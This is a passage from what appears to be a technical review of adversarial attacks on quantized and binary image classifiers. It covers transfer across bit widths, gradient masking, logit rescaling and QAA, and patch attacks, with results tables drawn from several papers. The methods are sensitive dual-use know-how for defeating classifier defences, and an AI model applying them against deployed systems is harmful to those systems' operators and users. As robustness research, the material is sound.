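DeepFool, the Boundary Attack and the Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 stop at the source's boundary or just past it, so m is close to zero. Transfer then depends on the sign of the difference between the errors, however small. If both signs are equally likely, about half the examples should fail on the second network. This is roughly what happened to Costa and Pinto's DeepFool examples at 16 bits on CIFAR-10 and on the person detector. At 8 bits most of them failed on both, as expected if rounding the input pushes the image back towards the original. But DeepFool examples left the coffee-plant network with only 8% accuracy at 16 bits, and most of them still worked at 8 bits, possibly because the rounding errors there were small compared with even DeepFool's slight overshoot. For linear boundaries, *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural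 Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022) likewise ties the transfer of smallest-change examples to how closely the two networks' boundaries agree, and recommends a detector whose boundaries differ from those of the network it protects.

A simple explanation for the Boundary Attack's poor transfer is that the attack moves along the source network's boundary and stops there, with almost no overshoot. Shrestha and Großmann argue instead that its perturbation points the wrong way, because the attack moves towards the original image rather than away from it. But the second network receives only the final image, so the route the attack took to reach it makes no difference.

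PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped, until it runs out of steps, so it usually overshoots by more. The universal perturbation in Shrestha and Großmann's tests also fits this account. They built it from small FGSM steps, yet it transferred better than FGSM when they allowed a larger total change. The images remained recognisable at perturbation sizes that ruined them under plain FGSM.

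Precision should hardly matter if an attack changes the input by the full amount allowed and the rounding error is small. Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Breaking TinyML* on the same kind of small CIFAR-10 classifier that Costa and Pinto used. They trained a separate full-precision network to imitate the classifier's answers, ran PGD on the imitation with ε = 8/255, and submitted the resulting images to the original. Accuracy fell to 38.0% when the original was an 8-bit network and to 40.2% when it was a 32-bit one. With FGSM, it fell to 50.0% and 51.1% respectively.

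These results are compatible with Costa and Pinto's finding of poor transfer, although Huckelberry and colleagues say they contradict it. Costa and Pinto's low transfer rates came mostly from attacks that stop early, and their AutoAttack examples transferred well. Huckelberry and colleagues' attack also had nearly the same effect on the 32-bit network, which is hard to reconcile with their description of it as specific to quantized hardware.

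In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the confidence setting κ directly fixes the overshoot m. At κ = 0, fooling the 2-bit linear model takes a change of 0.067 per coordinate. Fooling the full-precision model as well requires a κ of about 0.123 and a change of 0.19 per coordinate, almost three times as large. Because κ is in units of raw score, the same value can be a large margin on one network and a negligible one on another.

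Raising κ doesn't always help. Bernhard and colleagues struggled to find examples with both a wide margin and a small perturbation on their fully binary network. The best ones they reported, at κ = 5, had changes that a person would notice.

Adversarial training probably makes the overshoot smaller. A network trained this way resists most changes within the budget, so the attacks that succeed may do so only narrowly, and a small rounding error can undo them. That would help explain why Costa and Pinto's most transferable attacks lost more of their effect on adversarially trained networks, and why Fu and colleagues found poor transfer even with shared weights.

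It also suggests how the noise hypothesis of Fu and colleagues could work. PGD searches for the change that does the most damage at one precision, so it favours changes that the rounding errors at that precision happen to help. Those changes lose this advantage at another precision, where the errors are different. This explanation fits less well with their finding that attacks were less effective at a different precision however close the two were. The largest rounding error roughly halves with each added bit, so two high precisions should behave almost identically. Fu and colleagues inferred the shielding from these transfer results and did not measure the noise separately.

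### What a cosine of zero measures

The usual measure of gradient misalignment is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If g and h are the gradients of the two losses with respect to the input, it is

cos(g, h) = (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

Bernhard and colleagues found values "relatively close to 0" between all their CIFAR-10 networks, and the lowest for pairs that included the fully binary one. This matches the binary network's poor transfer. But separate training could also explain the low values, and the researchers did not compare two networks of the same precision to rule this out. For networks with rounded activations, the comparison also used straight-through gradients, which are approximate. Bernhard and colleagues suspect that the true gradients differ too, because examples made with SPSA, which doesn't use straight-through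 gradients, also transferred poorly.

An attack can transfer even when the cosine is low. If the target's score is roughly linear near the image, a change along the source's gradient has to be 1/cos times as long as one along the target's own gradient to have the same effect, or about eight times as long at a cosine of 0.12. A normal attack budget often allows a change that large. Changing each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.66, about 20 times the average change that DeepFool needed on Costa and Pinto's network.

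Measurements by Yang and colleagues support this. The gradients of their full-precision ResNet-34 had an average cosine of only 0.118 with those of 16 other networks of various architectures and bit widths. Yet adversarial examples made on it with MIM, an iterative attack that carries momentum from one step to the next, fooled seven standard full-precision networks 58% of the time on average. The attack had a large budget of 16/255. A cosine of 0.118 is also far larger than chance would produce. Two unrelated directions in a space with 100,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.003, and an ImageNet photograph has more pixel values than that space has dimensions.

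The cosine between two networks' gradients at the clean image also only partly predicts how well attacks with many steps transfer. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) tracked the gradients of pairs of networks during an attack and found that they could become less similar after the first few steps. Even so, when Bernhard and colleagues transferred attacks from their full-precision network to their 2-, 3- and 4-bit ones, BIM with 100 steps transferred better than single-step FGSM.

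Costa and Pinto report the most extreme figures. For both their CIFAR-10 network and their person detector, the cosine between the gradients of the 32-bit and 16-bit versions is 0.00, and it is the same between 32 and 8 bits. For their coffee-plant network, both values are 0.99. Because their integer networks provide no usable gradients, they converted each one back to 32-bit floating point and computed the gradient there. Each figure therefore compares two ordinary smooth networks that should differ only by the rounding of their weights. It can't describe the true slope of an integer network, which is zero almost everywhere.

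Two such networks should have nearly parallel gradients. In a single linear layer whose weights are typically a tenth the size of the largest one, rounding the weights to 8 bits would give a cosine of about 0.9997, and rounding to 16 bits would bring it even closer to 1. A deep network can magnify these errors, but a cosine of 0.00 at 16 bits is hard to believe. It also conflicts with the same paper's attack results. On CIFAR-10, PGD examples from the 32-bit network reduced the accuracy of the 16-bit one just as much at every budget, which should not happen if the gradients are at right angles. Architecture cannot explain the contrast with the coffee-plant network either, because that network has the same type of architecture as the person detector.

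A fault in the measurement seems more likely. The networks may have been so confident that their computed gradients rounded to zero, and the program may then have recorded the cosine as zero. In another test, Costa and Pinto estimated gradients on CIFAR-10 from small trial changes, and 70% of the entries were zero even for the 32-bit network, which has no rounding to cause this. A mismatch in how the converted networks scale their inputs could also produce a low cosine. In both cases, the zero cosines are weak evidence that changing the bit width changes the gradient's direction.

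### Architecture and capacity

The size of the gradient matters as well as its direction. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) treats the two as separate factors and links size to the complexity of the model. Stronger regularization, which keeps a model simpler, gave smaller input gradients and made the model harder to fool. In the margin condition, a smaller gradient means that the same change to the image moves the score less. Gradient sizes can be compared only between models trained with the same kind of algorithm, but gradient alignment can be used to compare any set of possible source models against one target.

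The number of parameters had little visible effect in Shrestha and Großmann's tests. Besides the ResNet-20 experiments, they tested adversarial examples from MNIST networks with 414,000 and 836,000 parameters on one with 1.7 million, at every combination of bit widths. The sources that worked best against other versions of the same network again tended to work best against the larger network.

Yang and colleagues found that the best bit width for the source depends on whether the target has the same architecture. The table shows how often their MIM examples fooled the target, so here a high number means a successful attack:

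| Made on | ResNet-18, 32 bits | ResNet-18, 2 bits | ResNet-34, 32 bits | ResNet-34, 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 32 bits | 100% | 85% | 83% | 78% |
| ResNet-18, 2 bits | 92% | 100% | 81% | 89% |
| ResNet-34, 32 bits | 90% | 81% | 100% | 77% |
| ResNet-34, 2 bits | 92% | 95% | 87% | 100% |

In three of the four comparisons, examples from the 2-bit source fooled the other architecture more often than examples from its 32-bit counterpart. Gradient alignment hardly explains this, because the average cosine was 0.1196 for the 2-bit ResNet-34 and 0.1180 for the 32-bit one. For sources based on ResNet-34, changing the target's precision lowered the success rate more than changing its architecture. Examples from the 32-bit version fooled the 32-bit ResNet-18 90% of the time, but the 2-bit ResNet-34 only 77% of the time. However, the two architectures are closely related, and the smaller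 one may be easier to fool.

The largest drop in attack success came between 8 and 5 bits. Examples from the 32-bit ResNet-34 fooled its 8-bit version 99% of the time, but the success rate fell to 79% at 5 bits and then stayed almost level down to 2 bits. In the other direction, examples from the 2-bit version fooled the 5-bit version 98% of the time and the 8-bit version 89% of the time. The size of the rounding error doesn't seem to explain this pattern, because it should cause the largest losses between the coarsest widths, where the levels are furthest apart. The drop would make more sense if the versions from 5 bits down had learned similar weights, different from those of the 8- and 32-bit versions.

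## Do low-precision networks resist attacks or only hide their gradients?

When a quantized network stays accurate under a white-box attack, either few adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget or the attack failed to find them. The most striking robustness claims are about networks with 1-bit weights and activations, and most of these claims turned out to rely on attacks that had failed. In one case, a small correction to the attack's gradient cut a network's accuracy under attack from 78% to almost zero.

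### How gradients fail

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) distinguishes three forms of gradient masking. A low-precision network can suffer from all three. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, as happens when activations are rounded. Stochastic gradients come from networks that make random choices at inference, such as drawing weights or bit widths at random, so a gradient computed for one draw may be wrong for the next. Vanishing or exploding gradients become too small or too large to use as they pass back through the network, and very large outputs can make them vanish.

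An attacker can work around each kind of gradient masking. They can use a smooth stand-in for the rounding (such as the straight-through estimator), average the gradient over many random draws, or rewrite the problem so that the gradient keeps a usable size. Athalye and colleagues tried these methods on nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference, all described as robust to white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partly.

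The same paper lists five warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack, which doesn't use the target's gradients, succeeds more often than a white-box one. Transfer attacks and gradient-free attacks both count.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
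- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) describes a ResNet-18 trained on FGSM examples with a budget of 16/255. It classified 71% of clean images correctly, 77% under FGSM at 8/255 and 88.5% under FGSM at 16/255, but its accuracy fell to 0% under PGD. Gomes plotted the loss of such networks along the gradient and found that it rose sharply close to the image and then fell, so a single large step landed beyond the peak.

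A defence can hide its gradients without showing any of these signs. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel et al., 2022) tested a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights and passes all five checks. The noise raised accuracy under PGD from 51% to 61%, but when the attack averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that of the network without noise. Testing with a single gradient-free attack can also mislead. In Gomes's tests, one published defence kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD and 73% under the gradient-free attack SPSA, but only 39% under AutoAttack.

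*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends further checks, including a gradient-free attack, an attack that uses only the predicted label, and a transfer attack from a model as similar to the target as possible. It also warns that gradient masking is much more likely in networks with quantized layers.

### The claim that binary networks are robust

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2017), in *Attacking Binarized Neural Networks*, made the best-known early case for low precision as a defence. They trained small convolutional networks on MNIST and restricted the weights and activations of the hidden layers to +1 and −1. Some of the binary networks also had a learned scaling factor, a small number that multiplies the activations. For the transfer attack, they trained a small full-precision network to imitate the target's answers and ran FGSM on the imitation. These are the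 accuracies of their largest networks:

| Network | White-box FGSM, ε = 0.1 | White-box FGSM, ε = 0.3 | Transferred FGSM, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 74% | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 89% | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with scaling factor | 73% | 16% | 54% |

The plain binary network looks far more robust than the full-precision one only when the attacker uses the binary network's gradients. At ε = 0.3, its accuracy on transferred examples was half its accuracy under the white-box attack, which is one of the warning signs of hidden gradients. The lack of a scaling factor seems to be the cause, because adding one removed the apparent robustness while keeping the weights and activations at 1 bit and slightly improving clean accuracy.

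Galloway and colleagues suspected gradient masking in their own results. The raw scores of a plain binary network were about four times as large as those of the other networks, and they reasoned that such large scores would make the gradients vanish, so they also tested scaled networks. They suspected that the jagged gradients of binary units caused a second kind of masking, and thought this gave even the scaled networks some advantage.

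Galloway and colleagues got their strongest results from networks with random weights in one layer. Every forward pass redrew each of these weights as +1 or −1, with a probability that depended on an underlying real number. An iterative attack therefore runs against what they call "a unique model at every step", and a direction that helped at one step may not help at the next. After 100 steps of a Carlini-Wagner attack, the best of these networks had 71% accuracy, compared with 29% for the best binary network with fixed weights and less than 2% for the best full-precision network.

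That advantage shrank as the attack continued. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was 38% for the random network and 19% for the fixed binary network, so the 100-step figures mostly reflected an unfinished attack. Each step also used the gradient from a single random draw, whereas Athalye and colleagues' remedy is to average over many. Transferred examples, which don't depend on the target's gradients, did more damage to the random networks than to the fixed ones. After adversarial training with PGD, the random networks kept 56% to 78% accuracy under transferred FGSM, while scaled binary networks with fixed weights kept about 95%.

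### When black-box attacks do better

Lin, Gan and Han (2019), in *Defensive Quantization*, found the same warning sign in a network with 2-bit activations. They were checking a defence by Adnan Siraj Rakin and colleagues, which passes each activation through a tanh function before rounding it and trains the network on PGD examples. They reproduced it with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, for comparison, trained a full-precision network and a 2-bit network that uses ReLU6, a common activation function that clips values to between 0 and 6. The transferred examples came from a separate VGG-16 network, also adversarially trained.

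| Network | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box (transferred) PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2 bits, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
| 2 bits, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

The tanh network was 20 points more accurate than the full-precision one under white-box attack but four points less accurate under black-box attack. Its true robust accuracy can be no higher than 61.57% and may be much lower. The ReLU6 network has the same bit width and shows no sign of gradient masking, so the tanh function causes the masking, not the rounding. This is probably because the slope of tanh is close to zero for large inputs.

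Bernhard and colleagues compared gradient-based and gradient-free attacks more systematically. Besides SPSA, they ran Zeroth Order Optimization (ZOO), which changes one pixel at a time by a tiny amount, estimates the slope from the change in the output probabilities, and then proceeds much like the Carlini-Wagner attack. The table gives the accuracy of their CIFAR-10 networks with rounded weights and activations:

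| Attack | Gradients | 32 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | Yes | 7% | 66% | 6% | 11% | 6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | Yes | 3% | 11% | 6% | 9% | 5% |
| SPSA | No | 0% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ZOO | No | 0% | 56% | 83% | 76% | 73% |

At 1 bit, SPSA did far better than BIM with the same budget, which is strong evidence of gradient masking. The Carlini-Wagner attack worked even though, like BIM, it used straight-through gradients. This may be partly because its loss depends on the raw scores rather than the probabilities, so large scores can't flatten the loss. The attack also made larger changes, up to 0.08 per pixel on average, compared with BIM's 0.03.

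At 2 to 4 bits, BIM worked about as well as on the full-precision network, so the straight-through gradient is evidently good enough there and these networks are no more robust. But ZOO failed on them almost completely. Bernhard and colleagues argue that rounding the activations either erases ZOO's tiny trial change, giving a slope of zero, or pushes a value to the next level, giving an enormous slope. SPSA works better on such a jagged function. On the networks with only rounded weights, ZOO reduced accuracy to 0% at every bit width.

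The few images on which ZOO succeeded needed only small changes, with an average ℓ2 distance of 0.13 at 2 bits, compared with 0.60 for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Bernhard and colleagues take this as a sign that ZOO estimates the true gradient better. A simpler explanation is that ZOO changed the network's prediction on only about 4% of the images at 2 bits, presumably the ones closest to the decision boundary.

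ZOO is equally misleading at 8 bits. Huckelberry and colleagues reprint results that Costa and Pinto obtained by attacking the 8-bit CIFAR-10 network directly. ZOO left its accuracy unchanged at 87.5% but cut the 32-bit version's to 24.7%. The Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted label, cut accuracy to 6.5% at 8 bits and 7.7% at 32 bits, so the 8-bit network has adversarial examples that ZOO failed to find. The Boundary Attack needed larger changes at 8 bits, up to 0.08 per pixel compared with 0.01, so the 8-bit network may still be harder to fool with small changes.

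### How rescaling the outputs restores the gradient

Gupta and Ajanthan (2022), in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, identified the cause of gradient masking in binary networks more precisely and found a fix that takes little computation. They first ran the masking checks on a binary ResNet-18. Extra PGD steps didn't strengthen the attack, and adversarial examples from a full-precision network lowered accuracy more than white-box ones. Accuracy did fall as the perturbation budget grew, so that check alone would not have revealed the masking.

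The gradient that PGD follows is the product of two factors:

∇ₓL = (p − y) · J

Here p is the list of class probabilities, y is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and J is the Jacobian, which holds the slopes of the raw scores z with respect to the pixels. The network computes p from z with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). If the correct class leads by a wide enough margin, p equals y and the first factor is zero.

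In a network with two classes, if the correct class's score leads by 6, the wrong class has a probability of 0.0025 and the gradient is usable. If it leads by 120, the probability is about 10⁻⁵², which 32-bit arithmetic stores as zero, so the gradient is zero too. PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a tiny gradient would be enough, but the sign of zero is zero and the pixel doesn't move, whatever the step size. Binary networks are prone to this because weights of +1 and −1 are much larger than ordinary weights and inflate the scores.

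The attacker can fix this by multiplying every score by the same positive number β before the softmax. This preserves the order of the scores, so the network makes exactly the same predictions, and any image that fools the rescaled network also fools the original. In the example, β = 0.05 reduces the lead from 120 to 6. The gradient becomes

∇ₓL(β) = (p(β) − y) · βJ

A large β makes the first factor vanish, and a β close to zero makes the second vanish, so the attacker needs a value in between. Gupta and Ajanthan offer two ways to choose it. The first method computes the Jacobian's average singular value, which measures how strongly the network stretches changes to its input, and sets β to the inverse of that value. It then lowers β if necessary to keep the probability of the correct class at least 0.01 below 1. With ten classes, this requires β to be less than 6.8 divided by the gap between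 the highest and lowest scores. For each image, the second method searches for the β that makes the gradient most sensitive to small changes in the image.

The effect on CIFAR-10 networks was dramatic. Every attack in the table had a budget of 8/255 and 20 steps:

| Network | Rounded to 1 bit | Clean | PGD | PGD, 20 random starts | Rescaled PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Weights | 93.2% | 27.0% | 17.9% | 0.0% |
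| VGG-16 | Weights | 91.5% | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | Weights and activations | 87.7% | 8.6% | 1.9% | 0.03% |
| VGG-16 | Weights and activations | 89.7% | 78.0% | 59.3% | 0.01% |

Ordinary PGD left the full-precision versions of both architectures with almost 0% accuracy. So the apparent advantage of binary networks, as much as 78 points, disappeared without a larger budget. Other attacks would have removed most of it too. An improved form of PGD with a loss based on the raw scores left the fully binary VGG-16 with 0.4% accuracy, and the gradient-free Square Attack left it with 17%.

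Further measurements by Gupta and Ajanthan support the explanation for the ResNet-18 with binary weights. If saturation wipes out an image's whole gradient at once, the measurements imply that the gradient was exactly zero for about a fifth of the images, close to the 18% that survived 20 random starts. The explanation fits the fully binary ResNet-18 less well, because its gradients were almost never exactly zero. Rescaling must have helped there in some other way, perhaps by letting more classes influence the direction of each step.

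### Rounded weights or rounded activations

The results for networks with rounded weights and full-precision activations seem to conflict. Bernhard and colleagues found no gradient masking in them, even at 1 bit, while Gupta and Ajanthan found a great deal. The most likely explanation is that the networks' output scores differed in size. Gupta and Ajanthan binarized every layer, whereas Bernhard and colleagues left the first and last layers at full precision, which allows the last layer to shrink the scores. In Gupta and Ajanthan's ImageNet tests, ordinary PGD and FGSM completely defeated binary networks that had full-precision first and last layers and a scaling factor in each layer.

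Rounding the weights therefore causes little masking by itself, and when masking does occur, the attacker can remove it by multiplying the scores by a constant. Rounding the activations adds another obstacle. ZOO, which relies on tiny trial changes to the input, did poorly at 1 to 4 bits and at 8 bits, and gradient-based attacks have to use the straight-through estimator. The estimator works well enough in the 2- to 4-bit networks and, with rescaling, in the fully binary ones.

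### What low precision does once masking is gone

In the most recent direct test, 8-bit rounding had almost no effect on robustness. Rehman and Shafique (2026), in *AERIAL*, attacked small networks that use recordings of electrical brain activity to identify which of four movements a person is imagining. They used 20-step PGD with five random starts and crafted the examples on differentiable simulations of the 8-bit networks. On the EEGNet architecture, the attack cut accuracy from 57.4% to 22.8% at full precision, to 22.6% after post-training quantization and to 22.5% after quantization-aware training.

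Rehman and Shafique also checked for gradient masking by transferring adversarial examples in both directions. Examples made on the full-precision network left the 8-bit versions with 22.7% to 22.8% accuracy, and examples made on the 8-bit versions left the full-precision network with 22.9%. Neither transfer lowered accuracy more than the corresponding white-box attack. The gradients of the 8-bit and full-precision versions had a cosine similarity of 0.998, which makes the values of 0.00 that Costa and Pinto reported even harder to believe. On an embedded processor, accuracy under attack was within 0.6 percentage points of the simulation, although the processor ran some layers at full precision.

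Evidence on networks below 8 bits is mixed. According to *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* (2025), 2- and 4-bit networks keep more accuracy than 32-bit ones at small attack budgets but lose it faster as the budget grows. The paper attributes the advantage partly to distorted gradients, which would make it gradient masking. Its tests included AutoAttack, which contains the gradient-free Square Attack, but that attack also did poorly on Gupta and Ajanthan's fully binary networks.

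Lin and colleagues concluded instead that ordinary quantization makes networks easier to fool. Under FGSM with a budget of 8/255, their full-precision Wide ResNet kept 39% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With rounded activations, it kept 30% at 5 bits, 19% at 4 bits and 8.5% at 2 bits. They attribute this to error amplification, in which the attacker's change grows from layer to layer until it is large enough for rounding to enlarge it. After the first layer, 3-bit rounding reduced the relative effect of the attack for budgets up to about 3 brightness steps and increased it for larger ones.

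This mechanism may be real, but FGSM is too weak to show that it lowers robustness. PGD left the same full-precision network with 1% accuracy at the same budget, so its 39% accuracy under FGSM was almost entirely due to FGSM missing adversarial examples. Lower precision could therefore have reduced robust accuracy very little at this budget.

Lin and colleagues' proposed fix, Defensive Quantization, has a similar problem. It adds a training penalty that discourages each layer from stretching differences between inputs. Under FGSM, the penalty raised the accuracy of a 1-bit network from 9% to 51%, but a full-precision network with the same penalty reached 49%, so rounding contributed little. Under PGD at 8/255, a 1-bit network with a stronger penalty was only 4% accurate. The method was more useful when added to PGD-based adversarial training, raising accuracy under that attack from 44% to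 50%.

Adversarially trained networks allow a more meaningful comparison because they have some robustness to lose. Gupta and Ajanthan trained a full-precision ResNet-18 and three binary-weight versions, each binarized by a different method, on PGD examples. Under the strongest attack on each network, the full-precision one kept 47% accuracy and the binary ones kept 39% to 42%. Accuracy under ordinary PGD was at most two points higher, so gradient masking hardly affects these results. In Lin and colleagues' 2-bit ReLU6 network, the loss from lower precision was smaller under white-box PGD, at less than two points, but it was six points under black-box attack and more than four on clean images.

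A larger network may make up for the lost precision. Galloway and colleagues tested networks on MNIST after PGD training, using FGSM at ε = 0.3. With 64 filters in the first layer, a scaled binary network kept 67% accuracy, compared with 80% for the full-precision network of the same size. With 256 filters, both kept about 85%. This comparison used only FGSM, so a stronger attack might still reveal a gap.

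## How can one attack be made to work at every bit width?

An attacker may not know the target's bit width, or may expect it to change from one image to the next. The attacks described so far use the loss of one network at one precision, so they can depend on details that rounding alters. An attacker can avoid this by raising the loss at several precisions at once, or by making a change so strong that rounding hardly affects it.

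### Training a source network at two precisions

Yang and colleagues take the first approach in their Quantization Aware Attack (QAA). QAA starts from a 2-bit source network, the kind that usually transferred best to other architectures in their tests, and trains it further so that it classifies images correctly at more than one precision. In general form, the training solves

minimise over w and β: Σ_q Σᵢ L(f_q(xᵢ, w, β), yᵢ)

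Here w stands for the weights, β for the quantizer's settings (the gap between levels and the offset), and q runs over the bit widths. Training at every width would take a lot of computation, so Yang and colleagues use only the two extremes, 32 and 2 bits. They leave out 1 bit because 1-bit networks are hard to train on ImageNet.

Even two widths cause trouble in the batch normalization layers, which rescale each channel using its average and variance. These statistics differ greatly between 32-bit and 2-bit weights, and a single set can't serve both. Rounding the activations causes no such conflict because it happens after the normalization. Yang and colleagues therefore keep the weights at 2 bits throughout and switch only the activations:

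1. Take a 2-bit network that has already finished ordinary training.
2. Train it for one more epoch, turning the rounding of activations on for one batch and off for the next.
3. Compute the adversarial example on this network in ten steps, again turning the rounding on and off from step to step.

The "32-bit" half of the method is thus a network with 2-bit weights and full-precision activations. Each attack step takes no more computation than a step on a single network. The finished image has to raise the loss both with and without activation rounding, so its effect can't depend much on rounding errors that occur in only one of those cases.

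Yang and colleagues added QAA to several existing transfer attacks on ImageNet, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the average share of adversarial examples that fooled the target, first with an ordinary ResNet-34 as the source and then with the QAA version. CIM and Admix transform the image at each step, and FIA targets the network's intermediate features.

| Attack | 7 standard full-precision networks | 5 adversarially trained networks | 9 quantized networks |
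|---|---|---|---|
| MIM | 58.2% → 79.1% | 23.3% → 34.6% | 81.9% → 93.7% |
| CIM | 88.9% → 93.5% | 73.8% → 82.6% | 94.1% → 97.7% |
| FIA | 83.6% → 90.3% | 51.5% → 64.7% | 94.8% → 98.0% |
| Admix | 67.3% → 79.6% | 29.4% → 44.9% | 63.9% → 95.0% |

The nine quantized targets were versions of ResNet-50, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2 at 2 to 8 bits. MIM with QAA fooled each of them at least 89.7% of the time, so one set of images worked across all these widths and all three architectures. QAA added little to CIM, which fooled the quantized networks 94% of the time without it.

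Targets with fewer bits were generally easier to fool. On ResNet-50, MIM with QAA succeeded on 91% of images at 8 bits and 97% at 2 bits, while ordinary MIM succeeded on 77% and 88%. Part of the increase at 2 bits may come from low-precision networks making more mistakes on unaltered images, if the success rates include those mistakes.

On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the improvement was larger. Ordinary PGD examples from a ResNet-56 fooled eleven quantized networks 42% of the time on average, and PGD with QAA fooled them 81% of the time. For one of these networks, a 1-bit AlexNet, the success rate rose from 34% to 80%, although QAA never used 1-bit numbers in training.

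### Where the gain comes from

Yang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method separately, with MIM against the seven standard networks. The average success rates are:

| Source network | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 32-bit network | 58% |
| Ordinary 2-bit network | 65% |
| QAA network, activations always rounded | 71% |
| QAA network, rounding switched on and off during the attack | 79% |

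The paper lists these results under ResNet-18, but the first and last rows match its main results for ResNet-34, so the labels are probably swapped. The other architecture shows the same order, with 57%, 60%, 63% and 72%. For both architectures, the largest single improvement came from switching the rounding during the attack, which in effect attacks two networks in turn.

An alternative is to attack a 32-bit and a 2-bit ResNet-34 together. Yang and colleagues tried this by averaging the two networks' raw scores, by averaging their probabilities, and by picking one network at random for each step. QAA did better than all three methods on every target except ResNet-50, where averaging the raw scores did slightly better.

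An attacker can get almost the same transfer without quantization, however, by using a collection of slightly different networks. LGV trains a network for ten more epochs, saves 40 copies along the way and attacks them in turn. Combined with CIM, it fooled the standard networks 94.0% of the time and the adversarially trained ones 82.4% of the time, compared with 93.5% and 82.6% for QAA. QAA needs a tenth of the extra training and a fortieth of the storage. LGV and QAA together reached 95.4% and 87.1%.

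Yang and colleagues say that QAA works by reducing gradient misalignment and quantization shift. But the average cosine similarity between the source's gradients and those of 16 target networks rose only from 0.118 with the 32-bit source to 0.125 with the QAA source, which seems too small an increase to explain a 21-point gain. QAA examples also moved the internal outputs of the 2- to 5-bit targets further than examples from the full-precision source did, but any attack that transfers better would probably do the same.

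Yang and colleagues also suggest that an adversarial example transfers better when the loss around it is flat. The source and target networks have slightly different loss surfaces, so an example in a wide region of high loss on the source is likely to have a high loss on the target too, whereas one on a narrow peak may not. They measured sharpness as how far the loss could fall when each input value changed by up to 0.001. On their scale, it was 146 for the 32-bit ResNet-34 and 61 for the 2-bit one, which fits the better transfer from the 2-bit source.

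Flatness explains the rest of the gain less well. The QAA version of ResNet-34 had a sharpness of 59, almost the same as the ordinary 2-bit network, yet attacks made on it transferred much better. For VGG-16, Yang and colleagues skipped the extra training and only switched the rounding of a finished network during the attack. Sharpness fell from 195 to 58, a larger drop than for ResNet-34, but MIM's success rate on the standard networks rose by only five points. The simplest explanation of QAA may be that an image that fools two different networks is more likely to fool a third.

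### Why patches survive rounding

A patch attack replaces a small region of the image and leaves the rest alone. If M is a mask with 1 inside the region and 0 elsewhere, and P is the patch, the altered image is

x′ = x ⊙ (1 − M) + P ⊙ M

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker may change the pixels in the region by any amount, so the patch is plainly visible, but someone could print it and place it in front of a camera. Two common versions are LAVAN, which the attacker trains on many images and positions, and Google's Adversarial Patch (GAP), which also allows for rotation and changes of size.

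Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique (2026), in *TriQDef*, made patches on full-precision networks and applied them to versions trained with rounding. The patches measured 6×6 pixels, or 3.5% of a CIFAR-10 image. The table gives the attack success rate, so a high number is bad for the defender:

| Network | Patch | 32 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56 | LAVAN | 86% | 83% | 76% | 73% |
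| ResNet-56 | GAP | 84% | 57% | 54% | 48% |
| VGG-19 | LAVAN | 89% | 86% | 80% | 77% |
| VGG-19 | GAP | 96% | 60% | 49% | 41% |

The same three researchers had already reported these results in *Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses*, where they state that patches succeed more than 70% of the time even at 2 bits. That is true of LAVAN on CIFAR-10 but not of GAP, which lost more than half its effect on VGG-19. LAVAN did worse on ImageNet, where its success rate on a ResNet-34 rounded after training fell from 98% at full precision to 65% at 5 bits and 52% at 2 bits. On two vision transformers, Swin-S and DeiT-B, it fell from 90–94% at full precision to 62–65% at 8 bits.

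Some of the losses at 8 bits are hard to explain by rounding, which barely changes a network at that width. With dynamic quantization, which does part of the rounding while the network runs, GAP's success rate at 8 bits fell from 96% to 42% on VGG-16 but only from 84% to 82% on ResNet-56. Neither paper explains the difference.

A strong local change should survive rounding better than a faint one spread over the image. Rounding makes the effect of a faint change on any one value erratic, but a patch can change a pixel by almost the full range, enough to cross several rounding levels at any precision. The researchers compared the outputs of the first three convolutional layers and found a strong response at the patch's location at every bit width.

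A patch trained on many images and positions also can't depend on fine details of any one image. Moving a LAVAN patch by 18 pixels in each direction lowered its success rate on ResNet-56 by only four points at full precision and three at 2 bits. Rotating it by 30 degrees had about the same effect. Larger patches lost less to rounding. The success rate of 12×12 patches fell from 96% at 32 bits to 85% at 2 bits, while that of 6×6 patches fell from 86% to 73%.

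The architecture mattered even less than the precision. A patch made on a full-precision ResNet-20 fooled the 2-bit ResNet-56 in 75% of cases, slightly more often than a patch made on the full-precision ResNet-56.

*Breaking the Limits of Quantization-Aware Defenses* also attributes the transfer to better gradient alignment. For patch attacks, the gradients of the 32-bit and 2-bit networks had a cosine similarity of 0.10, compared with 0.08 for PGD. The difference is small, so the size of the perturbation seems a more likely cause.

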